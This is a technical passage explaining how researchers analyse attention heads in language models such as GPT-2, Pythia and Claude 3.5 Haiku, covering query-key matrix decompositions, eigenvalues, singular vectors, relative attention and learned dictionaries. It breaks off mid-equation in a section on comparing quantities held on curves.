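The token table contains only the first part. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) plots a similar four-way split for heads in GPT-2 and BLOOM and reports that the separate plots contain information missing from the attention pattern.

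Softmax exponentiates the score, so these sums become products. For a given query, let P_j be the exponential of the two terms that involve the key's position, and F_j the exponential of the two that involve the key's token. Then

A_ij = P_j F_j / Σ_m P_m F_m.

P_j, once normalised, is the attention pattern the head would have if every position held the same token. Suppose a token 40 positions back has F = 10 and P = 0.01, and the previous token has F = 1 and P = 0.2. The products are 0.1 and 0.2, so the previous token gets twice the weight, even though its F is a tenth as large.

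One researcher applied this split to the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer and sorted them into types.

| Heads, numbered from 0 | Effect of position | Effect of the token |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mostly the previous five tokens | Detects known sequences, such as the pieces of a split word |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Falls off exponentially over about 50 tokens | Fairly similar for different query tokens; head 6 favours keywords, head 8 favours words like "the", and head 10 also favours repeats |
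| 1, 5 | Head 1 covers only nearby tokens, head 5 nearly all distances | Almost all the weight goes to earlier copies of the query token |
| 11 | Unclear | Unclear |

The token table almost fully describes where head 5 attends, because distance has little effect on its attention. For heads 3, 4 and 7, the table would give high scores to distant tokens that receive almost no weight. For the six heads with a slow decay, the rows are so alike that the table is close to a single list of key weights.

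The researcher used that last observation to approximate the combined output of all six heads as a decaying average of one fixed vector per token over roughly the last 50 tokens. They tested this approximation by using it to predict the activity of feed-forward neurons that respond to particular kinds of text, such as religious writing. The predictions roughly tracked the real activations and tended to fall on the correct side of the firing threshold, but individual values were off by about 0.5 in either direction. The approximation also assumes that the query word is "the", so the evidence is weaker for other query words.

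Other position encodings change the procedure. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty proportional to distance from each attention score, so the token table stays valid and the researcher only has to add one number per distance. Rotary encoding puts the rotation R(τ) inside the QK matrix, so every distance has its own table. For rotary models, O'Desky analyses the table for distance zero, which is a reasonable start but can mislead for heads whose scores change a lot with distance.

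### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Once the table exists, splitting the QK matrix helps to explain it. Any square matrix B is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T:

S(x, y) = ½ (B(x, y) + B(y, x)), T(x, y) = ½ (B(x, y) − B(y, x)).

Swapping the query and key tokens leaves S unchanged and flips the sign of T. So T(x, x) = 0, and a token's score with itself depends only on S.

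A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors p_1, p_2 and so on, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each has a real eigenvalue λ, the amount of stretch, and

S(x, y) = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)(p_i · y).

Along a direction with a positive eigenvalue, two tokens on the same side raise each other's score and two tokens on opposite sides lower it. A negative eigenvalue reverses both effects. When x and y are the same token, each product is a square, so positive eigenvalues can only raise a token's score with itself and negative ones can only lower it.

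In this example, one axis represents a category that several words share and has eigenvalue 2. The other represents individual identity and has eigenvalue −1. Cat is at (1, 1) and dog is at (1, −1). The score of cat with itself is 2·1·1 − 1·1·1 = 1, and its score with dog is 2·1·1 − 1·1·(−1) = 3. The full table also includes two colours, red at (−1, 1) and blue at (−1, −1).

| Query | cat | dog | red | blue |
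|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| dog | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| red | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| blue | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

Without the divisor √d, softmax gives the cat query weights of 0.12 on cat, 0.87 on dog and about 0.02 on the two colours combined. The head attends mostly to the other member of the category rather than to the word itself. Adding an antisymmetric part with off-diagonal entries 0.5 and −0.5 lowers the score of cat with dog to 2 and raises that of dog with cat to 4, while both words keep a score of 1 with themselves.

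*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), a paper on editing models that process images and text, describes the symmetric part as capturing mutual similarity of content and the antisymmetric part as capturing directional attention. This works as a first approximation, but "similarity" fits only the directions with positive eigenvalues. The cat table is symmetric, yet an identical word ranks below a related one.

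Negative eigenvalues are in fact necessary for two words to avoid themselves in favour of each other. If B(x, y) > B(x, x) and B(y, x) > B(y, y), adding the two inequalities gives

B(x, x) + B(y, y) − B(x, y) − B(y, x) = S(x − y, x − y) < 0.

So S must be negative along the difference between the two words. For cat and dog the sum is 1 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −4. The antisymmetric part cancels, so it can make cat attend more to dog than to itself, or dog attend more to cat than to itself, but not both. A constant added to any row or column also cancels, so this combination of four table entries is safer to measure than the diagonal alone.

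However, finding negative eigenvalues in a head is no discovery. O'Desky proves that, for almost any query and key weights, the symmetric part has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, provided the head has at most half as many dimensions as the residual stream. The identity

q · k = ¼ ‖q + k‖² − ¼ ‖q − k‖²

makes this easy to see. If q and k are the query and key of the same token, the score is a sum of 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign, in a head with 64 dimensions. The exceptions are special cases such as W_K = W_Q, where q − k is always zero. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found equal counts in every one.

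The sizes of the eigenvalues vary. By O'Desky's classification, the positive side is stronger in 57% of the heads, the negative side is stronger in 14%, and the remaining 29% are close to balanced. In GPT-2 small, the shares are 37%, 29% and 34%. O'Desky considers these measures useful for sorting heads but notes that they do not identify what a head computes. They come from the weights alone, and the effect on attention also depends on where the tokens lie.

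A sketch that ignores the antisymmetric part loses more in some models than in others. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that training a model to fill in missing words from both sides pushes the QK matrix towards symmetry, because each token in a pair serves as both query and key. Training it to predict the next token instead produces a few columns with unusually large entries. Consistent with this, they found that published encoder models such as BERT are more symmetric than decoder models such as GPT. O'Desky looked only at decoders, one head at a time, and found that between 76% and 99% of the heads in each model were more symmetric than a random product of the same shape. In a random product, S has about half the total squared size. Decoder heads therefore tend towards symmetry, but a researcher should check each head before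 dropping T.

Splitting the matrix can also create a false preference. Suppose all embeddings share a common vector b. The term B(x, b) is the same for every key, so it does not affect attention. But S(x, y) contains ½ B(y, b), which differs from key to key and looks like a real preference. To avoid this, the researcher can subtract the average embedding before the split and record its effect as a query, B(b, y), in a separate list of keys that the head favours in general.

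### Head L1H5 of GPT-2 small

L1H5 is head 5 in GPT-2's second layer, since the layers are numbered from 0. The token table needs more justification there than in the first layer. Elhage and colleagues show that a second-layer score expands into a direct term, which compares the two embeddings, and further terms in which a first-layer head has already moved information into the query, the key or both. Induction heads depend on one of these further terms, because a first-layer head writes the previous token into the key, so a direct token table would not show their rule at all.

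A researcher studying L1H5 in 2025 first looked at its attention patterns on hundreds of sequences and drew up three rules. A word attends to other words in its category, so "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse". It does not attend to itself or to repeats of itself. If the text contains no related word, it attends to the marker at the start of the text.

The researcher then built a prompt by shuffling words from hand-picked categories and marked the positions that the rules allow for each query. Each head's score was the average of −log P, where P is the share of its attention weight on allowed positions. L1H5 had the lowest score in the model, so it fit the rules best.

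To check the token table, the researcher replaced each of the four components that feed the head with its average output. Replacing the position vectors or the first attention layer made almost no difference to the measure, while the token embeddings and the first feed-forward layer mattered. The researcher therefore represented each token by its embedding plus the first feed-forward layer's response to it. This is a sensible way to handle first-layer processing, but a shuffled word list is an easy case because it contains few of the split words and familiar phrases that first-layer heads 3, 4 and 7 help to assemble. The first attention layer might matter more in ordinary prose.

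The researcher computed the score table, then grouped the 3,000 main English tokens with the Leiden algorithm, which finds sets of items more strongly linked to one another than to the rest. The groups were coherent categories. The highest scores for "red" went to variants of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", but not to "RED" or "Red". Similarly, the highest scores for "east" did not go to "East" or "eastern".

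The table reproduced the rules for the categories shown, with high scores within a category and low ones on the diagonal, where a token is paired with itself. The average score peaked at a cosine similarity of around 0.95 between the two tokens, instead of at 1. Most pairs had similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, so relatively few pairs determine the location of the peak. The researcher judged the match between the table and the head's real scores on text by eye and gave no figure for it.

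The symmetric part alone also reproduced the pattern, and the antisymmetric part produced much smaller scores between actual tokens, which is the reason for dropping it. The weights alone would not have justified this, since the antisymmetric part's largest singular value was 1.35, against 1.86 for the symmetric part.

The researcher attributed the self-avoidance to negative eigenvalues and reported that 33 of 64 were negative. O'Desky shows that the symmetric part has 64 negative and 64 positive eigenvalues, and that the 33 came from counting only the 64 largest in absolute value, so the count is not evidence for the explanation.

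The eigenvalue edit is better evidence, though weaker than it first appears. The researcher multiplied the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 and −0.5 and recomputed the table each time. Scores on the diagonal rose as the multiplier fell, while related words still scored highly with one another. In the toy example, the same three edits change cat's score with itself from 1 to 0.9, 2 and 2.5, and its score with dog from 3 to 3.1, 2 and 1.5.

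The diagonal scores had to rise. A token's score with itself is Σ λ_i (p_i · x)², so making the negative eigenvalues less negative raises it in any head, including one that has nothing to do with categories. The category scores could have disappeared, so their survival suggests that most of the category structure in L1H5 lies along directions with positive eigenvalues. The researcher edited the matrix behind the table, not the weights of a running model, so the result leaves open whether GPT-2 itself would behave differently after such an edit.

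Several tests are still missing:

- A comparison of predicted and real attention on ordinary text that played no part in forming the rules, with a number for the error.
- The same eigenvalue edit on several other heads, to see whether the category scores survive there too.
- The edit inside the running model, with a measurement of how the next-token predictions change.
- Ablation of L1H5 itself. The researcher ablated the components that feed the head but not the head, so we don't know whether the model needs it.
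- An account of what the head writes after "cat" attends to "dog".

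## Splitting the query-key matrix into pairs of directions

A table of token scores is of little use for a head deep in the model, because the head's input at each position is a sum of many earlier outputs, and no list of tokens covers all the possible sums. But the QK matrix is the same for every text, so a researcher can split it into simple pieces and check which ones produced a particular score.

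### Direction pairs and relative attention

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of direction pairs. For the QK matrix B = W_Qᵀ W_K, it is

B = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

The query-side directions u_k have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the key-side directions v_k. The singular value σ_k is the strength of pair k, and the pairs run from strongest to weakest. The score of query position i with key position j becomes

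s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

Term k is large only if the query token has a large component along u_k and the key token has a large component along v_k. The query's component along u_1 never combines with the key's component along v_2. In GPT-2 small, at most 64 terms are non-zero.

These directions stay the same under a change of basis in the query and key spaces because B stays the same, whereas the angles between keys can change. The directions do depend on lengths and angles in the residual stream, but layer normalisation rules out most changes of basis there, and the rotations it allows turn the tokens and the singular vectors together.

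In the earlier cat and dog example, the symmetric matrix had eigenvalues 2 and −1. Singular values cannot be negative, so the decomposition gives strengths 2 and 1 and puts the minus sign into the second pair, with u_2 = (0, 1) and v_2 = (0, −1). Cat, at (1, 1), scores 2 + 1 = 3 with dog, at (1, −1). The first pair also raises the score of red with blue, because both have a negative component on the category axis and the product of the two is positive. Each pair therefore covers two kinds of match, and a researcher who looks only at the positive end of each direction will miss the matches between negative components.

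A high score means little if every other key has one too. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore introduced relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of the other m − 1 keys:

r_ij = s_ij − (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{l≠j} s_il = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · (x_j − x̄)).

Here x̄ is the average residual stream vector of the other keys. For the cat query in a text of cat, dog, red and blue, dog's score is 3 and the scores of the other three keys (cat, red and blue) average −1, so dog has a relative attention of 3 − (−1) = 4. The category pair contributes 2.67 of this and the identity pair 1.33.

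A key with more than the uniform weight 1/m always has positive relative attention. Franco and Crovella's poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* lists this property as a reason for the definition. The property holds because a weight above 1/m means that exp(s_ij) exceeds the average exponential of the other scores, and that average is at least the exponential of their average score. A key with positive relative attention can still have a weight below 1/m. In the same text, the cat key has a relative attention of 1.33 but a weight of 0.12, less than the uniform 0.25.

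The whole procedure takes six steps.

1. Put the bias terms into the matrix. GPT-2 adds constants to its queries and keys, and appending a 1 to every token vector turns the score back into a single matrix product.
2. Choose a query and a key on which the head puts much of its weight.
3. Subtract the average of the other keys' vectors from the key's vector.
4. Compute the 64 terms.
5. Count how many of the largest terms it takes for their sum to reach the relative attention.
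6. Repeat on other texts and see whether the same pairs recur.

A head shows sparse attention decomposition when the count in step 5 is small. The count can be misleading when large terms cancel. For example, if the terms are 5 and −4, the relative attention is 1. The first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one, even though the second term is nearly as large in magnitude. Researchers should report the negative terms as well.

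In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) decompose a single matrix per head under rotary encoding, instead of a separate matrix for every distance between tokens. They rotate each token vector according to its position before applying B, and prove that this gives the correct scores under mild conditions. The same word therefore has a different component along u_k at different positions.

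They also object to relative attention because it replaces softmax with a linear function. For example, suppose a query's scores for four keys are 10, 9, −20 and −20. The first key has a relative attention of 20.3, and most of that comes from the two keys that receive practically no weight. If their scores fell to −40, relative attention would rise to 33.7, even though the attention pattern would hardly change. The terms then mostly explain why the head ignores the last two keys, rather than the more interesting question of why it prefers the first key to the second. Franco, Rohr and colleagues instead use the true softmax weight and a finer choice of candidate directions, which together make their traces of the earlier components that caused attention 2 to 10 times smaller.

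### First counts in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 256 such sentences. They had not yet introduced relative attention, so they decomposed the plain attention scores. They kept only the cases where a head put more than half its weight on one token, and they excluded attention to the first token, where heads often put their weight when there is no useful information to move.

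Usually 20 or fewer terms were enough, and often 2 or 3 were. The heads differed in ways that fit their known roles. L4H11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used a single pair. L8H6, which helps later heads avoid the repeated name, used about the same six pairs across sentences. L3H0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, had scores spread over many pairs. This makes sense because checking that two tokens are identical means comparing them in nearly every direction.

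When the same heads were not attending strongly, they used a consistent but completely different set of pairs. The number of pairs stayed small on 256 unrelated passages, so the task did not create the effect. Franco and Crovella also measured how strongly each token points along L9H9's key-side directions, and this separated names cleanly from other words. L9H9 copies the correct name to the end of the sentence, so the directions correspond to something a person would call a feature.

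### Why singular vectors might match features

Singular vectors are not defined in terms of features, so the two need not match. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, but a model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot make all of them perpendicular. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when the two do match, using a toy model where both can be observed.

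The model has 20 features, each with its own direction in a 10-dimensional space. A token is the sum of the directions of the features present in it, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1. One part of the training loss measures how well the model recovers the strengths of all 20 features from the token. The other measures how closely a single attention head matches a target pattern. The researchers set this pattern by choosing pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key, that should raise the attention score. The model learns both the feature directions and the QK matrix.

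Without the head, the features settled into 10 pairs, one per dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then trained the model with a head that should attend when feature 0 is in the query and feature 1 is in the key. The trained QK matrix had one large singular value, with u_1 along feature 0 and v_1 along feature 1. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, so the other 18 shared eight dimensions.

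Their main theorem covers this single-pair case. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in queries, let Y hold those that can occur in keys, and write Σ_X = X Xᵀ and Σ_Y = Y Yᵀ. If the head should attend when x_1 meets y_1, the best QK matrix is

B = α (Σ_X⁻¹ x_1)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1)ᵀ,

where α is a positive constant. This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along Σ_X⁻¹ x_1 and Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1. Multiplying by the inverse is known as whitening, and it corrects for overlap with the other features.

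Whitening can change a feature's direction, as an example with two features in a plane shows. If x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), then Σ_X⁻¹ x_1 = (1, −0.75). This vector is perpendicular to x_2, so projecting a token onto it detects x_1 and ignores x_2, but its cosine with x_1 is 0.8. A singular vector is thus the best direction for reading a feature, which can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Multiplying (1, −0.75) by Σ_X gives back (1, 0), so a researcher who knows Σ_X can recover the original direction. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and the two directions are the same.

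The proof uses the fact that two softmax patterns are equal only if their scores differ by a constant. Subtracting one key's score from the rest removes this constant. The remaining product must be zero for every combination of tokens, and because the tokens vary in every direction, the trained matrix must equal the target matrix.

Franco and colleagues' theorem assumes that the rank-one matrix above generates the target pattern. They therefore prove that training would recover this matrix, but not that a head would learn a rank-one matrix if the target were more complicated. The ideal target is a score of 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A head generally cannot achieve this when the other features already span the space, because no direction can be perpendicular to all of them. In the toy model, it can do so only because the features move.

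Franco and colleagues attribute this movement to the part of the loss that rewards recovering the features. Overlap between features makes them harder to recover, while the head can match the attention target equally well under many arrangements of the features, because its singular vectors can move with them. Another theorem formalizes this argument for two pairs, assuming that the QK matrix is fixed, that the first pair already lies along the matrix's singular vectors, and that the loss includes a penalty proportional to the squared overlap between the two key features. Under these assumptions, if some arrangement without overlap fits the attention target as well as any other, the best solution has no overlap.

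The order of events in training fits this explanation. In a run with four feature pairs, the first query-side singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then the corresponding feature abruptly turned towards perpendicular. In a larger run with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, all the pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target scores. Alignment also held across five random seeds and a wide range of loss weights, context lengths and head sizes.

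It is less clear that a language model could make room in this way, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small share one residual stream, and the features that matter for one head cannot all be perpendicular to the features that matter for the rest. Franco and Crovella suggested a weaker condition in 2024, that only the features a head uses together for one task need to be nearly perpendicular. This is more plausible, but they offered it as a hypothesis.

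### Uneven feature geometry

Real features are not spread evenly. Franco and colleagues measure the unevenness by writing Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X) for N features in D dimensions and taking the largest factor by which E_X stretches any vector, which is zero for an even spread. They estimated this factor for GPT-2 small using the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. It was between 10 and 55, depending on the layer.

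Their guarantee for uneven features does not extend that far. If E_X and E_Y both have size c, the sine of the angle between the feature and the singular vector is less than τ/(1 − τ), where τ = 4c² + 4c. This bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only when c is less than about 0.11.

They therefore tested larger values by experiment. They froze 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along one random direction until the unevenness reached 50, and trained only the head. They repeated this for five random directions. Even near the largest value they had seen in GPT-2, the average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. Undoing the whitening improved the match considerably.

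A cosine of 0.75 is not far above chance. For a random direction in ten dimensions, the best match among ten perpendicular vectors averages about 0.6. The experiment also started from features of interest that were exactly perpendicular, and stretched them along only one direction. It shows that strong unevenness need not destroy the match, but it is weak evidence that a given singular vector in GPT-2 closely matches a feature.

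### Tests in Pythia and GPT-2

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, and a token pair contains only a few features that matter to the head, only a few terms of the relative attention should be large. In the toy model, this held late in training when the relevant features were present, but the terms stayed spread out when those features were absent.

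For Pythia-160M they used 130 checkpoints, one sentence about Simon, Andrew and a basketball, and 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. They measured how evenly the n terms t_1, …, t_n share the total with

S = (Σ |t_k|)² / (n Σ t_k²),

which is 1 when all terms have equal size and 1/n when only one is non-zero. Apart from the division by n, this is the participation ratio that Gupta and colleagues used for eigenvalues. S fell over training, averaged across the 12 heads, with a curve much like that of the toy model. By the end, reaching the relative attention typically took between 1 and 4 direction pairs. Not every head became strongly sparse, which Franco and colleagues suggest may reflect a larger number of relevant features. In the trained GPT-2 small, 128 sentences with varied names and wording also gave small counts for most of the heads they studied.

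A few dominant singular values could produce the same result without any match between directions and features. As a control, the researchers randomly rotated each head's singular vectors while keeping its singular values, and the fall in S over training disappeared. The sparsity therefore depends on how the singular vectors lie relative to the tokens. But this rotation changes the matrix, so the terms no longer add up to the head's actual score. A stricter control would apply the same rotation to the queries and keys, which preserves their dot product and splits the actual score into 64 terms along arbitrary directions.

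The largest terms in Pythia often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because each term is the singular value multiplied by the two tokens' components along the pair. A singular value of 2 with components of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a term of 0.5, while a singular value of 0.2 with components of 5 and 4 gives a term of 4. A researcher who keeps only the pairs with the largest singular values, as in ordinary low-rank compression, could discard the ones the head uses. For the same reason, the rank of the QK matrix is a poor guide to how many directions a sketch needs.

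The analysis above describes how a score divides up, but it doesn't show whether changing a direction would change the head's attention. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) had tested this in *Talking Heads*, on a similar task, by replacing the outputs of certain heads with scaled singular vectors from the weights. One direction for heads that inhibit a name, and two for heads that detect duplicates, were enough to control which name a later head avoided. Random heads and other components had no such effect. The directions controlled the relative position of the name to avoid, whatever the name was, though a researcher could easily have mistaken this for a feature of the name itself.

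### When a singular vector is not a feature

Singular vectors are not well defined when two singular values are equal. Suppose B is the identity in a plane, and a query and a key are both (2, 0). In the original basis, the score of 4 comes from a single term. But any perpendicular basis of the plane gives an equally valid decomposition, and turning the basis by 45 degrees splits the score into two terms of 2. Near-equal values cause the same problem in practice, because a small change in the weights can rotate the vectors a long way. The toy experiments with several pairs avoided ties by giving every pair a different target, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15, so they did not test heads with several equally important features. If two neighbouring singular vectors rotate between late checkpoints while the plane they span stays the same, the researcher should describe the plane rather than the individual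 vectors.

A head can also have more relevant features than dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave a toy head five dimensions and between five and ten feature pairs. The strongest pairs still matched one singular vector each, while all the pairs with the lowest targets ended up on the weakest one. The head could not tell apart the features that shared this vector, and could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. If language models behave the same way, the directions with small singular values, which matter so much in Pythia, are also the most likely to hold several features at once.

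Nearly all tokens share some directions. Relative attention cancels a shared direction on the key side if every key has the same amount of it, but not on the query side. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may follow a shared direction instead of a feature. In a poster, Franco and Crovella also report signals that produce attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one, that receive large weights without contributing much. Such a direction can be real and strongly affect attention, but it describes when the head is idle, so no content feature will match it.

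Sparsity does not settle which of these cases applies, because a feature and a common direction can each produce a single large term. Franco, Rohr and colleagues looked for meaning more directly in tens of thousands of signals that their method found in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Most of these signals used a single singular direction. One language model wrote a short description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and another judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By their statistical criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The researchers call these interpretations suggestive. The test does not compare signals with arbitrary directions, so a signal can pass it without being easier to describe than an arbitrary direction.

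### Learning the pairs from attention patterns

Another approach is to learn the direction pairs by training a second model to reproduce the head's attention patterns. This takes more compute and only approximates the head, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular and there can be more pairs than the head has dimensions.

| Method | Directions | Which ones combine | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
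| Singular value decomposition | Perpendicular, computed from the weights | Query direction k with key direction k | At most 64 per head in GPT-2 small |
| Bilinear sparse dictionaries | Learned at any angle, shared by all heads in a layer | Any query direction with any key direction, until a learned mask removes most combinations | 25,000 to 51,000 per layer after masking |
| QK diagonalisation, rank one | Learned at any angle | Query direction i with key direction i | Set by the researcher |

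*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, from a 2023–24 research training programme, tests this on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Training has two steps. In the first, one network encodes the residual stream as sparse query features and another encodes it as sparse key features, with 2,400 features available to each. The loss compares the resulting attention pattern with the real one, so the networks don't have to capture differences in queries and keys that softmax would flatten anyway. Two extra losses combine the learned keys with the real queries and the learned queries with the real keys. Without them, the networks could apply the same arbitrary rotation to queries and keys and still reproduce the pattern.

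The second step identifies which features matter to each other. With 12 heads, there are 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million, combinations of two features and a head. A mask trained on real text removed more than 99.9% of them. Sorting the combinations by strength would not have been enough, because two features can have a high score together but never occur in the same text. Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model recovered almost all of the performance lost by removing the patterns altogether. However, removing the patterns does less harm than removing most other components, so there was less performance to recover.

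On average, the mask left between about 2,000 and 4,000 combinations per head, far more than the 64 terms of the singular value decomposition. But the networks used few of their features. In layer 2, for example, only 144 query features and 524 key features stayed active, and the numbers in the other two layers were similar. The researchers think this is probably partly because a layer's attention depends on surprisingly few features and partly because the networks were poorly trained. They also describe many of the surviving features as opaque.

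Some results agree with earlier findings from other methods. In layer 10, L10H0, which copies names, and L10H7, which suppresses copying, had the same strongest pair for names. The two heads therefore select similar tokens but use them in opposite ways. No decomposition of the QK matrix could reveal that difference. Another query feature, active on a large share of tokens, paired with a key feature that responds only to the marker at the start of the text. This pair is a learned counterpart of the attention sinks that Franco and Crovella found.

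QK diagonalisation keeps the one-to-one pairing of the singular value decomposition but allows many more pairs. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, describes the method. One encoder turns a head's queries into features, and another does the same for its keys. The attention score is the sum over i of query feature i times key feature i. Training penalises both the number of active features and differences from the real attention pattern.

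Jermyn and colleagues struggled to match the real attention patterns with rank-one pairs while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. For induction, about 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they allowed. The rest were inactive or cancelled one another out. Many of the induction features were specific, including one for surnames and one for words about spatial directions. The team suspects that a reasonable number of rank-one pairs may be unable to reproduce how attention patterns form, and moved on to versions in which each feature compares several dimensions at once.

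This is compatible with the 1 to 4 pairs that sufficed in Pythia, because the two studies measured different things. Franco and colleagues counted the largest terms for one token the head attends to, in heads already known to matter for a single task, whereas Jermyn and colleagues tried to account for the whole attention pattern, including all the keys that receive little weight. The type of head probably matters too. L3H0 spread its scores over many pairs because it compares whole tokens, and an induction head does something similar when it checks whether an earlier token matches the current one. A short list of direction pairs approximates a head well if the head looks for one particular property in the query and another in the key. If the head compares the same quantity in both tokens, the list will either be long or leave out most of the comparison.

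## Describing heads that compare quantities held on curves

Numbers are useful for finding a shorter description of a head that compares the same property in two tokens, because researchers can label them exactly. A model reading text with a fixed line width has to make such a comparison. The current token's vector holds the number of characters so far on the line, an earlier newline token's vector holds the width of a previous line, and some head has to determine how close the count is to the width.

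### Why a straight line is a poor place for a number

Suppose the model stores the count i at b + i u and the width k at c + k w, so that each quantity lies along a straight line. For any QK matrix B, the score is

s = (b + i u)ᵀ B (c + k w) = p + q i + r k + t i k,

where p, q, r and t are fixed numbers. If the width is fixed, the score is a straight-line function of the count, so it can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. The head can attend to the newline more and more as the line fills up, but it can't attend most when exactly five characters remain.

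In the Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) make this argument for lines through the origin, where only the product t i k remains. They add an argument about resolution. If 150 counts were a fixed distance apart along a ray, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1, and layer normalisation would remove most of the difference. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. On a curve that bends through a few dimensions, the vectors can have similar lengths while neighbouring counts stay far enough apart to distinguish.

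Curves may also appear for reasons unrelated to any head. The probability that two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* proves that this kind of regularity produces the circle of months and the curve of years in word-embedding models. So finding a quantity on a curve is not by itself evidence that a head uses the curve to compare anything.

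### A high linear fit on a curve

Researchers usually look for a number in a model with a linear probe, a regression that predicts the number from the residual stream vector. R² measures the share of the number's variance that the prediction accounts for. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, a linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. A linear probe can also reach a high R² when the count lies on a curve, so this result does not show that the count lies on a line.

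But if we place 150 points evenly around half a circle and predict each point's number from its two coordinates, R² is also 0.985. The probe finds one direction along which the points are in order, here the diameter that joins the two ends of the arc. It doesn't measure how the points vary in other directions. On a helix the fit can be perfect, because the probe uses the position along the axis and ignores the rotation.

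A low fit is also inconclusive, because a probe that assumes a line can miss a number that the model stores precisely. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found nearly the same wave-shaped number embeddings across families of language models. They argue that any assessment of how accurately a model encodes numbers has to take the waves into account.

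### The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20 and so on up to 150. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines correctly with high probability at every width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", the model should continue the same line.

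They found the shape of the count in four steps.

1. Label each token with the number of characters since the last newline, including the token itself.
2. Average the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gives 150 vectors.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most.
4. Plot the averages along those directions.

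Six directions held 95% of the variance in the averages, though individual tokens scatter around those averages. The averages look like a helix along the first three directions and form a more complicated twist along the next three. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 classifier probes, one for each count, and the predictions had a root mean square error of 5 characters. Six directions held 82% of the variance in these probes' weights. The team trained another 150 probes for line width, which the model stores on the newline tokens.

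The cosine similarities between the 150 averages have a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Neighbouring counts have a high similarity, more distant ones have a negative similarity, and still more distant ones have a positive similarity again. The probes show the same pattern. It arises from squeezing many vectors into few dimensions. Suppose the ideal is a circle of points, each similar only to its close neighbours. The best five-dimensional approximation consists of a constant and two waves, one that completes a single cycle around the circle and one that completes two. If the waves have equal weight, two points an angle φ apart have the similarity

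(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ) / 5.

The similarity between two points is 1 when they are 0 degrees apart, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 near 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere that attract their nearest neighbours and repel all the others, and the same ripples formed. A researcher who sees faint extra bands in a head's score table should therefore consider ringing before concluding that the head has a second function. The bands usually matter little for attention because softmax suppresses the lower scores.

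### Setting an offset by rotation

A small example shows how a head can compare two numbers on a circle. Let count i lie at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle of radius 1, and let width k lie at 2k degrees on the same circle. W_K leaves the widths where they are, and W_Q turns each count by a further 10 degrees. The score is then the cosine of the angle between them,

s = cos(2i + 10 − 2k) = cos 2(r − 5), in degrees, where r = k − i

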